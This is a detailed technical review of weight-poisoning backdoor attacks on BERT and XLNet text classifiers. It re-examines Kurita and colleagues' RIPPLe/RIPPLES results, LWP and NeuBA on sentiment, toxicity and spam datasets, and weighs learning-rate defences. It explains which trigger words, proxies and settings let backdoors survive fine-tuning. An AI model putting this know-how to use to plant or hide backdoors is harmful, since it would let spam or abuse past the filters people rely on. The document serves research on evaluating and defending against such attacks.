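OffensEval, a 2019 research contest, collected tweets by searching for words and phrases common in political arguments and insults, including "you are", "gun control", "antifa" and "conservatives". Two crowd workers judged whether each tweet was offensive, and a third broke the tie when they disagreed, which happened about 40 per cent of the time. With so much disagreement, a clean macro F1 of about 80 is unsurprising, and some of the classifier's errors are probably tweets on which reasonable people differ.

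The search terms also seem to have influenced what classifiers learn. Kurita and colleagues list the words most typical of inoffensive tweets, which include "thank" and "beautiful", but also "conservatives" and "##fa", probably the second half of "antifa" after BERT has split it. The dataset's makers searched for the last two subjects, and the tweets about them in this sample happened to be inoffensive more often.

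The published toxicity results are based on a small number of tweets. Kurita and colleagues report sixteen toxicity LFRs below 100 per cent, and thirteen of them equal a whole number of tweets out of 240, the number of offensive tweets in the contest's test set. With 240 tweets, each one accounts for 0.42 percentage points of the LFR, and the margin of error at 50 per cent is 6.3 points, wider than for sentiment.

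The three exceptions include both clean-model baselines, 7.3 and 13.9 per cent. The first is also hard to reconcile with the clean macro F1 of 80.2. To get that score, a classifier that missed only 7.3 per cent of the offensive tweets would have to flag about 22 per cent of the 620 inoffensive tweets in the test set, which is possible but unusually high. The team may have averaged several runs or measured the baseline on other tweets, or the inserted trigger words may make a clean model more likely to answer "offensive". Small differences from the toxicity baseline are therefore weak evidence.

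Jigsaw 2018 comes from a public competition to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers could give a comment several labels, such as "insult" or "threat", and backdoor studies reduce these to toxic and non-toxic. Only about a tenth of the comments are toxic, so accuracy is a poor measure.

The Founta Twitter dataset, introduced by Founta et al. (2018), labels tweets as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. There were originally more labels, but crowd workers used "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" interchangeably, so these were merged. Tweets with negative sentiment and offensive words were deliberately added because abuse is rare in a random sample. Open swearing is easy for a classifier to spot, which may be why BERT scores 93.9 on this dataset and only about 80 on the other two datasets.

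HSOL (hate speech and offensive language) labels tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Most are labelled offensive language. The toxic class in a two-class version could therefore be small or very large, depending on whether the researchers count offensive tweets as toxic.

All the toxicity datasets pose a problem for studies of rare triggers. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and Yang and colleagues point out that some swear words contain pieces identical to the trigger words they used. A string that is rare as a word may therefore be fairly common as a piece, and clean fine-tuning on toxic posts will then change its embedding.

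### Where the spam and the legitimate mail came from

Spam datasets are hard to build because publishing someone's inbox violates the privacy of everyone who wrote to them. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues avoided this problem by building Ling-Spam from legitimate messages posted to Linguist, a moderated mailing list, and spam that Androutsopoulos had received.

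They acknowledge that the posts cover a narrower range of topics than ordinary email, but note that the list also carries job advertisements, software announcements and occasional angry replies. Their filter used naive Bayes, a method that combines the evidence from individual words as if the words were independent. It classified 96.4 per cent of the messages correctly using only 50 words. Its best result was 97.1 per cent, using 100 words, and the figures they give for that version imply a macro F1 of about 94. A filter that ignored word order could therefore classify nearly all of this dataset correctly twenty years before the backdoor studies. The words that Kurita and colleagues found most typical of the dataset's legitimate mail include "language" and "linguistics".

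Cui and colleagues' version of Ling-Spam also appears to reuse training or development messages for testing. They list 2,604 messages for training, 289 for development and 580 for testing, but the first two sets already add up to 2,893, the entire dataset. *UOR* also reports a test set of 580 messages. If it uses the same split, its clean scores on Ling-Spam partly reflect memorization.

The Enron spam dataset is a later attempt at more realistic data. It uses the emails of Enron employees, which became public after the energy company collapsed. In *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras (2006) combined individual employees' mail with fresh spam, kept the messages of each class in order of arrival, and varied the proportion of spam over time to imitate a personal filter that learns as the mail comes in.

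The legitimate emails and the spam come from different sources and years. Singh (2019) lists the sources in *User-centered Spam Detection using Linear and Non-Linear Machine Learning Models*. The 16,545 legitimate emails come from six employees' mailboxes and date from December 1999 to March 2002. The 17,171 spam messages come from four collections made outside the company, and about 12,000 of them date from December 2003 or later. Metsis and colleagues paired each mailbox with spam from one or two of these collections, and in all six pairs the spam starts in or after the month the legitimate mail ends.

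They did remove some obvious clues by deleting the headers and HTML formatting and dropping spam in non-Latin scripts, because the legitimate mail had none. But the words still reveal the source. In Kurita and colleagues' list for Enron, the strongest signs of legitimate mail include the company's name, "2001", "vince" and "louise". Vince Kaminski and Louise Kitchen owned two of the six mailboxes. Layout is also a clue. When Singh trained a classifier on one of the six sets and ranked the features it relied on, counts of lines, words, punctuation marks and single characters ranked above any particular word.

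A filter could probably score close to 99 on Enron by recognising the company's mail from around 2001, without learning much about spam. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and a direct test would mask the names, the company and the dates, then measure how far the score falls. Kurita and colleagues attribute the difficulty of poisoning this dataset to the spam, which mentions drugs and get-rich-quick schemes so often that the right answer is obvious. The legitimate mail is just as easy to recognise. A trigger therefore has to make the model classify an email about cheap pills as legitimate, when the model may identify legitimate mail largely by signs that it came from Enron.

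Pooling the data also makes the dataset much less realistic. "Vince" and "louise" come from different mailboxes, so Kurita and colleagues must have combined at least two. Their filter therefore learned from more than one person's mail, although the dataset's makers designed the data to test one person's filter at a time.

### How close the proxy datasets are to the targets

In their domain-shift tests, Kurita and colleagues use IMDb, Yelp and Amazon as proxies for SST-2; Jigsaw and the Founta set as proxies for OffensEval; and Ling-Spam as a proxy for Enron. Yang and colleagues use Amazon and Yelp as proxies for IMDb, and Jigsaw as a proxy for the Founta set.

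The sentiment datasets are similar. Of the ten words in IMDb's list for positive reviews, five ("great", "excellent", "best", "perfect" and "amazing") are also on both the Yelp and Amazon lists, and a sixth is on the Amazon list. Few of the words are specific to one subject. The clearest example is "delicious" in the Yelp list. IMDb is the natural proxy for SST-2 because both are about films, although an IMDb review is about twelve times as long as an SST-2 sentence.

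The accuracy of Yang and colleagues' clean models is another way to judge how close the datasets are. BERT fine-tuned only on IMDb reached 93.5 per cent accuracy. Models trained first on Yelp reached 94.1, and those trained first on Amazon reached 94.9. Training on Amazon removed about a fifth of the errors, and training on Yelp about a tenth. This fits their observation that Amazon has many more film reviews than Yelp. A checkpoint poisoned with Amazon reviews could therefore be attractive to a user, since apart from the backdoor it is a better starting point than plain BERT.

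The toxicity datasets differ more than their shared label suggests. Yang and colleagues place Jigsaw and the Founta set in the same domain, but Jigsaw consists of comments between Wikipedia editors that average 70 words, while the Founta set consists of tweets that average 17. Training first on Jigsaw raised the clean score on the Founta set only from 93.9 to 94.1. The word list for inoffensive text in Jigsaw includes "please", "help" and "sorry", which people use when working on an article together, while the Founta list includes "love", "happy" and the hashtag sign. OffensEval, which also consists of tweets, has more words in common with the Founta list than with Jigsaw's.

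The spam datasets, Ling-Spam and Enron, are the most distant pair. The spam in both advertises things to strangers, but the legitimate mail has almost nothing in common, and the two datasets' word lists share no entries. This difference particularly handicaps an attacker who wants triggered emails to look legitimate, because the legitimate mail in the attacker's data is mostly about linguistics. Many companies' mail would probably resemble Enron's more than a linguistics list does, so this pair may understate what an attacker with a better proxy could do.

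### Benchmark filters and working filters

A filter that catches nearly all the spam in a collected dataset may do much worse on the mail a person receives. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe an early experiment by Mehran Sahami and others, in which a filter caught 98.3 per cent of the spam in a collected test set but only 80.0 per cent in a second test on one user's incoming mail. The second test had only about 45 spam messages, so the 80.0 per cent figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way, but the drop was larger than that. Spam also changes as advertisers move to new products and wording, and the newest spam in the Enron dataset is now 21 years old.

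Deployed spam filters can also use information that these datasets leave out. In Sahami's first test, the filter caught 94.3 per cent of spam using words alone and 98.3 per cent when it also used clues such as whether a message had an attachment. Mail services can check the sender and the links too. A backdoor in the text classifier does not affect these other checks, so the share of triggered spam that reaches an inbox could be well below the LFR.

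A strict threshold for blocking spam helps the attacker. Benchmarks usually use whichever label has the higher probability, but most people would much rather delete some spam than lose a real email. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested a filter for which blocking one legitimate message was as bad as letting 999 spam messages through. Its best version blocked no legitimate mail and caught 63.7 per cent of the spam, so more than a third got through without a trigger. BERT would do better than a word-counting filter from 2000, but any filter with a strict threshold will have a higher clean-model baseline than the 0.4 per cent in the 2020 spam test. A trigger would also only have to lower the predicted probability of spam slightly to get a message through.

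## The 2020 experiment by Kurita, Michel and Neubig

Later studies reused much of the set-up from Kurita and colleagues' 2020 paper. Shen and colleagues used all nine of its datasets, and Li and colleagues kept its batch size, its three passes of fine-tuning and most of its trigger words. Kurita and colleagues conclude that their best attack can succeed up to 100 per cent of the time, but most of the perfect scores came from film reviews. On spam, the best attack that left the filter usable flipped the label of 57.8 per cent of spam messages.

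### Design

Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller version of BERT on SST-2 for sentiment, OffensEval for toxicity and Enron for spam. The attacker wanted the classifiers to label texts containing a trigger as positive, inoffensive or legitimate, respectively.

The triggers were "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books often used for pre-training. The team picked triggers at random and inserted one into each SST-2 sentence, three into each tweet and 30 into each Enron email. They based these numbers on average lengths of 11, 32 and 328 words, or about one trigger for every 11 words.

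The team inserted triggers into a random half of the poisoning examples and relabelled them, then trained BERT on the resulting data with BadNet, RIPPLe or RIPPLES. They tested each attack with full knowledge of the fine-tuning data and under domain shift.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig chose the strength of RIPPLe's penalty and the number of training steps on a poisoned version of IMDb. They took the settings that worked best without lowering clean performance by more than 2 points and used them for every other dataset, with one exception for spam.

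The user fine-tuned the model on clean data for three passes in batches of 32, with a learning rate that started at 0.00002 and fell steadily during training. These are ordinary settings for BERT. In the default test, the attacker used the same learning rate and batch size for poisoning, although in principle the attacker doesn't know the user's settings.

### Results at the default settings

Each cell gives the LFR after fine-tuning, then the clean score (accuracy for SST-2, macro F1 for the other two).

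| Fine-tuned on | Poisoned on | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** (clean model: 4.2 / 92.9) | SST-2 | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
| | IMDb | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| | Yelp | 100 / 90.8 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.3 |
| | Amazon | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.4 |
| **OffensEval** (clean model: 7.3 / 80.2) | OffensEval | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
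| | Jigsaw | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
| | Founta Twitter set | 79.5 / 77.3 | 87.1 / 79.7 | 100 / 80.9 |
| **Enron** (clean model: 0.4 / 99.0) | Enron | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
| | Ling-Spam | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

Ten of the twelve SST-2 rates are exactly 100, and an eleventh is one sentence short. This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning, even when the attacker has only product reviews. Shen and colleagues got the same result with five RIPPLES checkpoints of their own, one for each trigger word, and a single copy of the trigger was enough on SST-2 for all five.

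Nearly every score on this test is 100, so it can't rank the attacks. BadNet, which makes no allowance for fine-tuning, does as well here as the two methods designed to survive it. An attack that barely survives fine-tuning would score the same as one that could survive much more. The scores differed when the team raised the learning rate and used smaller batches.

The default SST-2 test can only compare how much the methods damage clean accuracy. BadNet has the lowest accuracy in all four settings, though with full data knowledge it trails RIPPLe by only about 14 of the 872 sentences. Kurita and colleagues write that RIPPLe and RIPPLES also harm clean performance less than BadNet on the other tasks, but in their results with Jigsaw as the proxy, BadNet has the best macro F1 of the three.

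The one low rate on SST-2, BadNet's 14.5 per cent after poisoning on IMDb, is more likely the result of a damaged model than of fine-tuning erasing most of the backdoor. The model's clean accuracy is 83.1 per cent, almost ten points below the clean model's. If its error rate were the same for both classes, it would label about 17 per cent of negative sentences positive without any trigger, so an LFR of 14.5 per cent could occur with no backdoor at all. The clean model's 4.2 per cent is therefore the wrong baseline, and the team would have needed to run the poisoned model on the same sentences without triggers.

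The attacks' results differ more on OffensEval, but only under domain shift. With full data knowledge, all three again score at or near 100 per cent. RIPPLES beats RIPPLe by 16 points with Jigsaw as the proxy and by 13 with the Founta set, differences well outside the sampling error for 240 tweets. RIPPLe leads BadNet by 6 to 8 points, which is too small a lead to be sure of on Jigsaw. Replacing the triggers' embeddings, the step that RIPPLES adds, therefore helped most. Even the lowest rate, 74.2 per cent, is ten times the clean-model baseline, so no attack on toxicity failed.

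### Spam

Spam is the only task on which the attack is clearly limited. RIPPLES got 57.8 per cent of triggered spam past a filter that still worked almost perfectly on ordinary mail, compared with 0.4 per cent for a clean filter. The backdoor is real and would be useful to a spammer, but the attacker had full data knowledge, meaning access to the user's own training dataset, and put 30 triggers in each spam email.

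The 60.5 per cent that RIPPLES reached from Ling-Spam is slightly higher, but it is much weaker evidence because the filter's macro F1 was only 68.8. If all the filter's errors were missed spam, it would let through about 57 per cent of spam with no trigger, and the triggers would add less than 4 points. If all its errors were on legitimate mail, the backdoor would be strong, but the filter would block more than half of the company's real email. The user would throw the filter away in either case. The second case is more plausible because the RIPPLe filter from the same proxy had an equally poor macro F1 but let through only 24.5 per cent of triggered spam, so most of its errors were probably on legitimate mail.

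Using Ling-Spam as a proxy doesn't always do this much damage. When Li and colleagues poisoned checkpoints on it and fine-tuned them on Enron, clean F1 was 98.6 or higher. Training length may explain the difference. Li and colleagues made five passes over the poisoned data. Kurita and colleagues trained RIPPLe and RIPPLES for 5,000 batches of 32 on every dataset. That is two or three passes over the larger version of SST-2, but about 55 over Ling-Spam's 2,893 messages. Training for that long on so few messages could easily damage a model too much for three passes of fine-tuning to repair.

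### Does spam give itself away?

Kurita and colleagues conjectured that the result on Enron was poor because the spam is too obvious for a trigger to outweigh. Li and colleagues repeated this a year later, but neither team tested it. Most of the evidence since then suggests that it explains at most a small part of the result.

The triggers flipped even film reviews that the poisoned model had confidently classified as negative. The 2020 paper prints three negative sentences to which the model gave a 0.10, 0.11 and 0.81 per cent chance of being positive. Inserting triggers raised the chance to 100 per cent for each. The team presumably chose striking examples, but an LFR of 100 per cent means that every negative sentence flipped.

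*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) came closest to a direct test. Its task-agnostic attack, NeuBA, trains BERT further on books so that each of six rare symbols, such as "⊗", produces a fixed summary vector. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 21,716 Enron emails, with the same learning rate and batch size as the 2020 experiment but five passes through the data instead of three. One symbol got 92.5 per cent of spam past the classifier, averaged over five random seeds, and macro F1 on clean mail stayed at 98.7. With RoBERTa, a later model built much like BERT, 100 per cent of spam got through.

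These rates are slightly inflated because each seed's rate comes from the best of the six symbols, though an attacker could find that symbol by sending test messages. If a single symbol can override the spam's contents, those contents can't be why RIPPLES reached only 57.8 per cent with 30 triggers.

Li and colleagues' own results are also hard to reconcile with the explanation they repeat. They inserted one trigger per text and fine-tuned at a higher learning rate. When the attacker had the user's dataset, RIPPLe flipped 85.2 per cent of the spam in Ling-Spam and 20.4 per cent in Enron. Clean models scored 99.5 on Ling-Spam and 99.0 on Enron, so the spam was about equally easy to recognise in both, yet the attack was much less effective on Enron.

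A weakness of this comparison is that the backdoor had more time to fade on Enron, which has many more emails. Three passes over Enron take about 2,000 weight updates, compared with about 240 for Ling-Spam. But the amount of fine-tuning can't explain the whole difference between tasks, since backdoors survived about 6,300 updates on SST-2, and Zhang and colleagues' backdoors survived about 3,400 on Enron.

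Shen and colleagues provide the best support for the conjecture. They counted how many copies of a trigger were needed to change a text's predicted label. Their task-agnostic attack needed an average of 1.53 copies on IMDb and 5.02 on Enron. Neither text length nor the amount of data explains the gap, since the sampled texts were similar in length (299 and 327 words) and the team normally fine-tuned on 8,000 examples from each dataset. RIPPLES checkpoints poisoned on SST-2 needed 4.03 copies on IMDb and 9.30 on Enron, but in that comparison the spam task was also further from what the attacker had trained on.

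Enron resisted these attacks more than film reviews of the same length, but it is less clear whether the spam is the reason. In a task-agnostic attack, the trigger may become tied to "spam". The evaluator then has to test it on legitimate mail, which in Enron is as easy to recognise as spam.

A more recent rerun of NeuBA puts the datasets in a different order. *Patronus* (2025), a study of defences against backdoors that transfer between tasks, gives these rates for undefended models:

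| Fine-tuned on | LFR, clean model | LFR, NeuBA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.0 | 75.9 | 67.9 |
| Ling-Spam | 4.1 | 40.9 | 36.8 |
| Enron | 0.4 | 31.5 | 31.1 |
| IMDb | 9.3 | 11.2 | 1.9 |

Here both spam datasets were much easier to attack than IMDb. The rate for Enron is a third of what Zhang and colleagues found with the same attack. The two teams' results differ too much to treat 57.8 per cent as a fixed property of spam.

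### Two other possible reasons

The choice of trigger words may explain part of the trouble on Enron. Zhang and colleagues tested triggers that occur in the fine-tuning data, and on Enron these worked less than 20 per cent of the time on average. Triggers whose embeddings were less like those of any word in the data worked better. Kurita and colleagues checked that their triggers were rare in books, but they do not report how often the triggers occur in the emails. "Mb" is a common abbreviation for megabytes, and "cf" can stand for cubic feet, a unit that employees of a gas trader might well use. If the triggers are fairly common in the Enron emails, fine-tuning would have changed their embeddings directly.

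Counting them would take minutes. A high count would not be conclusive, because Shen and colleagues found that even "the" could still work as a trigger after fine-tuning. Their finding may not apply to RIPPLES, however, because their attack stores the backdoor in the model's layers, while RIPPLES relies partly on the embeddings.

This dependence on embeddings also raises a doubt about the 57.8 per cent figure. RIPPLe alone had an LFR of 0.4 per cent on Enron, so everything RIPPLES achieved there depended on replacing the triggers' embeddings. The new embeddings came from words typical of Enron's legitimate mail, such as "vince" and "thanks". Inserting 30 triggers may therefore have much the same effect as writing "thanks, Vince" throughout a spam email. The attack would still succeed, but it would rely on the model's ordinary knowledge of Enron mail, not on a separate hidden rule that fine-tuning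 could erase.

Kurita and colleagues tested embedding replacement on its own, but only on SST-2 and with a higher learning rate. It flipped the classification of 30 to 39 per cent of negative sentences. The missing test for spam is to insert 30 of the real words into each email and run a clean filter on the result.

An evaluator could also easily check the original conjecture that obvious spam resists the backdoor. They could sort the spam by the filter's confidence without triggers. If the conjecture is right, the flips should be concentrated among the emails with the lowest confidence.

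### Trigger counts, tuning and the number of runs

The three tasks use different numbers of triggers, so their LFRs are not directly comparable. Enron looks harder to attack than SST-2 even though each email contains 30 triggers and each review sentence only one. With one trigger per email, the gap would probably be wider. The clean model's LFR of 0.4 per cent shows that 30 nonsense words don't make an ordinary filter pass spam.

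Using a fixed number of triggers per dataset also treats short and long texts differently. Thirty triggers make up almost a quarter of a 100-word email, where any human reader would notice them, but only 3 per cent of a 1,000-word email. Shen and colleagues object to fixed counts because one trigger may never work in a long text, while many triggers may always work in a short one. They prefer to report the smallest number of triggers that flips each text. This gives more information than an LFR at a single count, and it could have separated the attacks that tied at 100 per cent if the texts were long enough to need several triggers.

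Using IMDb both to choose the settings and as a proxy for SST-2 is less of a problem than it may seem. An attacker who has a proxy dataset would naturally tune on it. The results also show no sign that this gave IMDb an unfair advantage, since RIPPLe and RIPPLES did just as well with Yelp and Amazon, and BadNet did far worse with IMDb than with either.

The spam tuning is more of a concern. The team used held-out Enron emails to choose the weaker penalty that RIPPLe needed for spam detection, but the Ling-Spam attacker is supposed to have no Enron emails. If the Ling-Spam attacks used the weaker penalty, as the list of settings indicates, they benefited from data that a real attacker would lack.

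The comparison with BadNet may also be uneven. The paper's appendix lists 1,250 training steps for BadNet and 5,000 for the other two attacks, but according to its text, the team limited BadNet to 5,000 because more steps reduced its clean accuracy on IMDb. If 1,250 is correct, RIPPLe and RIPPLES used four times as many poisoned batches, and some of their advantage on OffensEval could come from longer training.

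Neither the main results nor the appendix includes an LFR from before fine-tuning. The 57.8 per cent on Enron could therefore have fallen from 100 per cent, or the checkpoint might never have scored higher. BadNet's 74.2 per cent on OffensEval is ambiguous in the same way. Training on Jigsaw's long comments may have produced a weaker response to triggers in tweets, which fine-tuning then left unchanged.

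Kurita and colleagues also don't state how many runs each result is based on. This hardly matters where almost everything scores 100, but it matters a great deal for spam. Zhang and colleagues' five runs on Enron had a standard deviation of 14.5 points. If RIPPLES varies half as much, we couldn't tell from one run whether its true average is nearer 50 per cent or 65.

### XLNet and the position of the trigger

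The team repeated the sentiment test on XLNet, a 2019 model of similar size to BERT. The clean model had an LFR of 6.5 per cent. The poisoned models' LFRs were:

| Poisoned on | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0 | 99.1 | 100 |
| IMDb | 94.9 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Yelp | 50.5 | 97.2 | 100 |
| Amazon | 94.9 | 99.5 | 100 |

Clean accuracy was between 93.0 and 94.3 per cent throughout, compared with 93.9 for the clean model. The main finding therefore does not depend on BERT, and BadNet comes last in every row. RIPPLe and RIPPLES are still too close to the maximum score to compare. IMDb is the only proxy where RIPPLe led, by about two sentences.

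BadNet again had one bad result, but on a different dataset. With BERT it failed on IMDb and scored 100 on Yelp, while with XLNet it did well on IMDb but lost half its effect on Yelp, this time in a model with normal clean accuracy. This suggests that the attack sometimes fails by chance, rather than that one proxy is worse than another. Repeated runs would have shown which explanation is right. The toxicity and spam results come from BERT alone, because the team did not repeat those tests on XLNet.

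The five sentiment runs used different random seeds and trigger positions, so they also tested whether position matters. Because the LFR was 100 per cent each time, Kurita and colleagues conclude that position has minimal effect. This is probably right for short review sentences, but a moderate effect would not show up in an LFR already at its maximum, and a 19-word sentence leaves little room to vary the position. The result can't be extended to a single trigger near the end of a long email.

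The same test is weaker evidence about variation between runs than it appears. All five models had a clean accuracy of 92.3 per cent, with a standard deviation below 0.01 per cent. One sentence in 872 is worth 0.11 points, so if that standard deviation is correct, all five models got exactly the same number of sentences right. This would be very unlikely if they were poisoned and fine-tuned separately. Either the standard deviation is a misprint, or the seeds changed only where the triggers were placed and the fine-tuning was the same each time.

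## Results under other learning rates, datasets and text lengths

The perfect scores reported in 2020 came from one set of fine-tuning settings. Because a real user might choose others, Kurita and colleagues changed the settings one at a time, using RIPPLES on SST-2 with full data knowledge.

| Change to the default settings | LFR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.3 |
| Weight decay of 0.00001 | 100 | 91.3 |
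| SGD optimizer instead of Adam | 100 | 91.4 |
| Batches of 8 instead of 32 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002 | 65.0 | 90.1 |

The weight decay and SGD changes were probably too mild to test much. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and 0.00001 is a thousandth of a common setting. Adam rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, while SGD uses the raw gradients and usually needs a much higher rate. If the rate stayed at 0.00002, SGD would hardly have changed the model, and accuracy would have stayed high only because the attacker had already trained the checkpoint on SST-2.

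In this test, the size of the updates affected the backdoor far more than their number. Batches of 8 gave four times as many updates, about 25,000 instead of 6,300, and the LFR hardly fell. The higher learning rate made each update two and a half times as large, and the LFR fell by 35 points. With both changes, the LFR was 63.1 per cent, about the same as with the higher rate alone.

### All three attacks at the higher rate

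Kurita and colleagues also ran every attack with both changes. Each cell gives the LFR, then the clean score.

| Fine-tuned on | Poisoned on | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** (clean model: 6.3 / 90.9) | SST-2 | 39.5 / 89.5 | 50.5 / 90.2 | 63.1 / 90.7 |
| | IMDb | 10.3 / 76.6 | 29.6 / 89.8 | 52.8 / 90.1 |
| | Yelp | 25.5 / 87.0 | 14.3 / 91.3 | 50.0 / 91.4 |
| | Amazon | 14.7 / 82.3 | 10.3 / 90.4 | 55.8 / 91.6 |
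| **OffensEval** (clean model: 13.9 / 79.3) | OffensEval | 56.7 / 78.3 | 64.2 / 78.9 | 100 / 78.7 |
| | Jigsaw | 57.1 / 79.9 | 65.0 / 79.6 | 81.7 / 79.2 |
| | Founta Twitter set | 49.6 / 79.6 | 66.7 / 80.4 | 91.3 / 79.3 |

The attacks that tied at 100 per cent on SST-2 now differ widely. RIPPLES leads RIPPLe by 13 to 46 points, and RIPPLe poisoned on Amazon scores barely higher than the clean model. BadNet's rates from IMDb and Amazon are poor evidence of a backdoor, because those models make so many ordinary mistakes that they could produce the same rates without one.

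The backdoors survived better on OffensEval. Each tweet contained three triggers instead of one, and the smaller dataset gave only about 5,000 updates, so either difference could be the reason.

RIPPLES did better because it replaces the embeddings and then trains the model. It flipped 50 to 63 per cent of negative sentences. Replacing the embeddings alone flipped 30 to 39 per cent, and replacing them after RIPPLe's training instead of before flipped 26 to 38 per cent. The new embedding therefore seems to work as a starting point for the poisoning. The gradient penalty did not always help. With Amazon as the proxy, BadNet with replaced embeddings flipped 57.2 per cent, compared with 55.8 for RIPPLES.

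The backdoor might have faded because the user's learning rate differed from the attacker's, rather than because the user's rate was high. To check, the team poisoned new RIPPLES checkpoints with the user's higher rate and smaller batches. The LFR was 60.2 per cent from SST-2, 53.1 from Yelp and 56.7 from Amazon, all within sampling error of the earlier results. The IMDb run diverged. Matching the user's settings did not help the attacker and lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

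The backdoors weakened more in XLNet. RIPPLES fell to between 28.3 and 40.2 per cent, and the other two attacks ended within about 3 points of the clean model's 12.9 per cent. But the clean XLNet model's accuracy also dropped, from 93.9 to 85.4 per cent, which was lower than every poisoned model's. The clean run probably went badly, which would make the 12.9 per cent baseline too high.

### Layerwise poisoning

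Li and colleagues built LWP to survive high learning rates. They fine-tuned at 0.0001 for sentiment and 0.00005 for spam, in batches of 32, and inserted one trigger per text. They also tested a version of LWP whose trigger is a pair of words that must appear together. These are the LFRs after fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuned on | Poisoned on | BadNet | RIPPLe | LWP | LWP, word pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
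| **SST-2** (clean model: 8.9) | SST-2 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| | IMDb | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| **IMDb** (clean model: 8.6) | IMDb | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| | SST-2 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| **Ling-Spam** (clean model: 0.7) | Ling-Spam | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| | Enron | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| **Enron** (clean model: 0.4) | Enron | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |
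| | Ling-Spam | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |

On SST-2, LWP still worked on about half the texts when BadNet and RIPPLe were close to the baseline. Most of the sentiment rates are multiples of 0.5 per cent, which suggests a test on 200 texts, so the sampling error is probably larger than usual. With 200 texts, a rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is still far too small to explain LWP's lead.

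Li and colleagues also tested each layer of the fine-tuned model for the backdoor by making a prediction from that layer's summary vector. The lower layers still responded strongly to the trigger, and the LFR fell only in the top few layers. This supports their idea that fine-tuning changes the lower layers least.

The LWP paper left RIPPLES, the strongest competitor, out of its comparison on the grounds that an attack that edits embeddings directly could not be compared fairly. RIPPLES kept 65.0 per cent at half of LWP's learning rate, but the two have no published results at the same settings, so LWP's advantage is unproven.

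The word pairs did best on spam. The team guesses that the model has to learn a connection between the two words, and that fine-tuning does not easily erase it. But the pairs did slightly worse than single words on sentiment, so the explanation can't be general.

### A high learning rate as a defence

Kurita and colleagues suggest that a user could counter weight poisoning by fine-tuning at a learning rate just below the point where training diverges. Li and colleagues' results fit this suggestion for the older attacks. All of these attacks worked at a learning rate of 0.00002, but the LFRs of BadNet and RIPPLe were below 50 per cent by 0.00007. Zhang and colleagues also found that their task-agnostic backdoor weakened as the learning rate rose, on all three language tasks they tested.

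Raising the learning rate from the default reduced the RIPPLES model's accuracy on clean sentences from 92.3 to 90.1 per cent. A user who tries both rates and keeps the more accurate model will keep the one in which the backdoor still works. Zhang and colleagues also warn that high rates can damage clean performance.

A high learning rate does not always cause this loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues' clean model scored 92.5 per cent on SST-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, only slightly below the 92.9 per cent that Kurita and colleagues got at 0.00002. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports tests of several learning rates on models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words. After 25 passes of clean fine-tuning, attack success was 99 or 100 per cent at learning rates up to 0.00003. At 0.0001, attack success was 33, 69 or 0 per cent, depending on the weight decay, and clean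 accuracy was still at least 99 per cent.

The last three results are a good reason not to rely on this defence. The backdoor's success rate fell to 33 per cent with no weight decay but rose to 69 per cent with a little, and the backdoor disappeared with a lot. Each rate comes from 100 examples, so sampling error can't explain the rise from 33 to 69, and the outcome may vary a great deal between runs. The user doesn't know the trigger, so they can't test whether the backdoor is still there.

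The stronger attacks also remain too effective at a high learning rate. In the BERT tests above, RIPPLES and LWP still flipped half or more of the SST-2 sentences in nearly every case, and RIPPLES flipped at least 81.7 per cent of offensive tweets. On XLNet, however, RIPPLES flipped at most 40.2 per cent of the sentences. A spammer can send the same message many times, so a trigger that works half the time is very useful. Raising the learning rate is an easy precaution against crude attacks, but a user who distrusts a checkpoint should use another one.

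Kurita and colleagues could not test the defence on spam because training diverged at learning rates above 0.00002. The Enron data can't fully explain the divergence, since Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the same collection at 0.00005 and got clean F1 scores of 98.2 or higher.

### More triggers in longer texts

LWP's LFR was 51.0 per cent when Li and colleagues poisoned on IMDb and fine-tuned on SST-2, but 15.0 per cent when they poisoned on SST-2 and fine-tuned on IMDb. They suspected that text length caused the difference, because one trigger in a 230-word review has far more competing text than one in a short sentence. To test this, they put more triggers into the IMDb reviews. The rates for one trigger match those of the models poisoned on SST-2, so the test presumably used those models.

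| Triggers per review | BadNet | RIPPLe | LWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 14.5 | 40.4 |
| 10 | 37.0 | 17.5 | 55.7 |

Ten triggers in 230 words is one per 23 words, close to the one per 19 words in an average SST-2 test sentence. At that density, LWP and RIPPLe scored within a point of their SST-2 results of 56.5 and 18.0. The LWP backdoor therefore persisted after fine-tuning on IMDb, but one trigger was too weak to activate it in most reviews.

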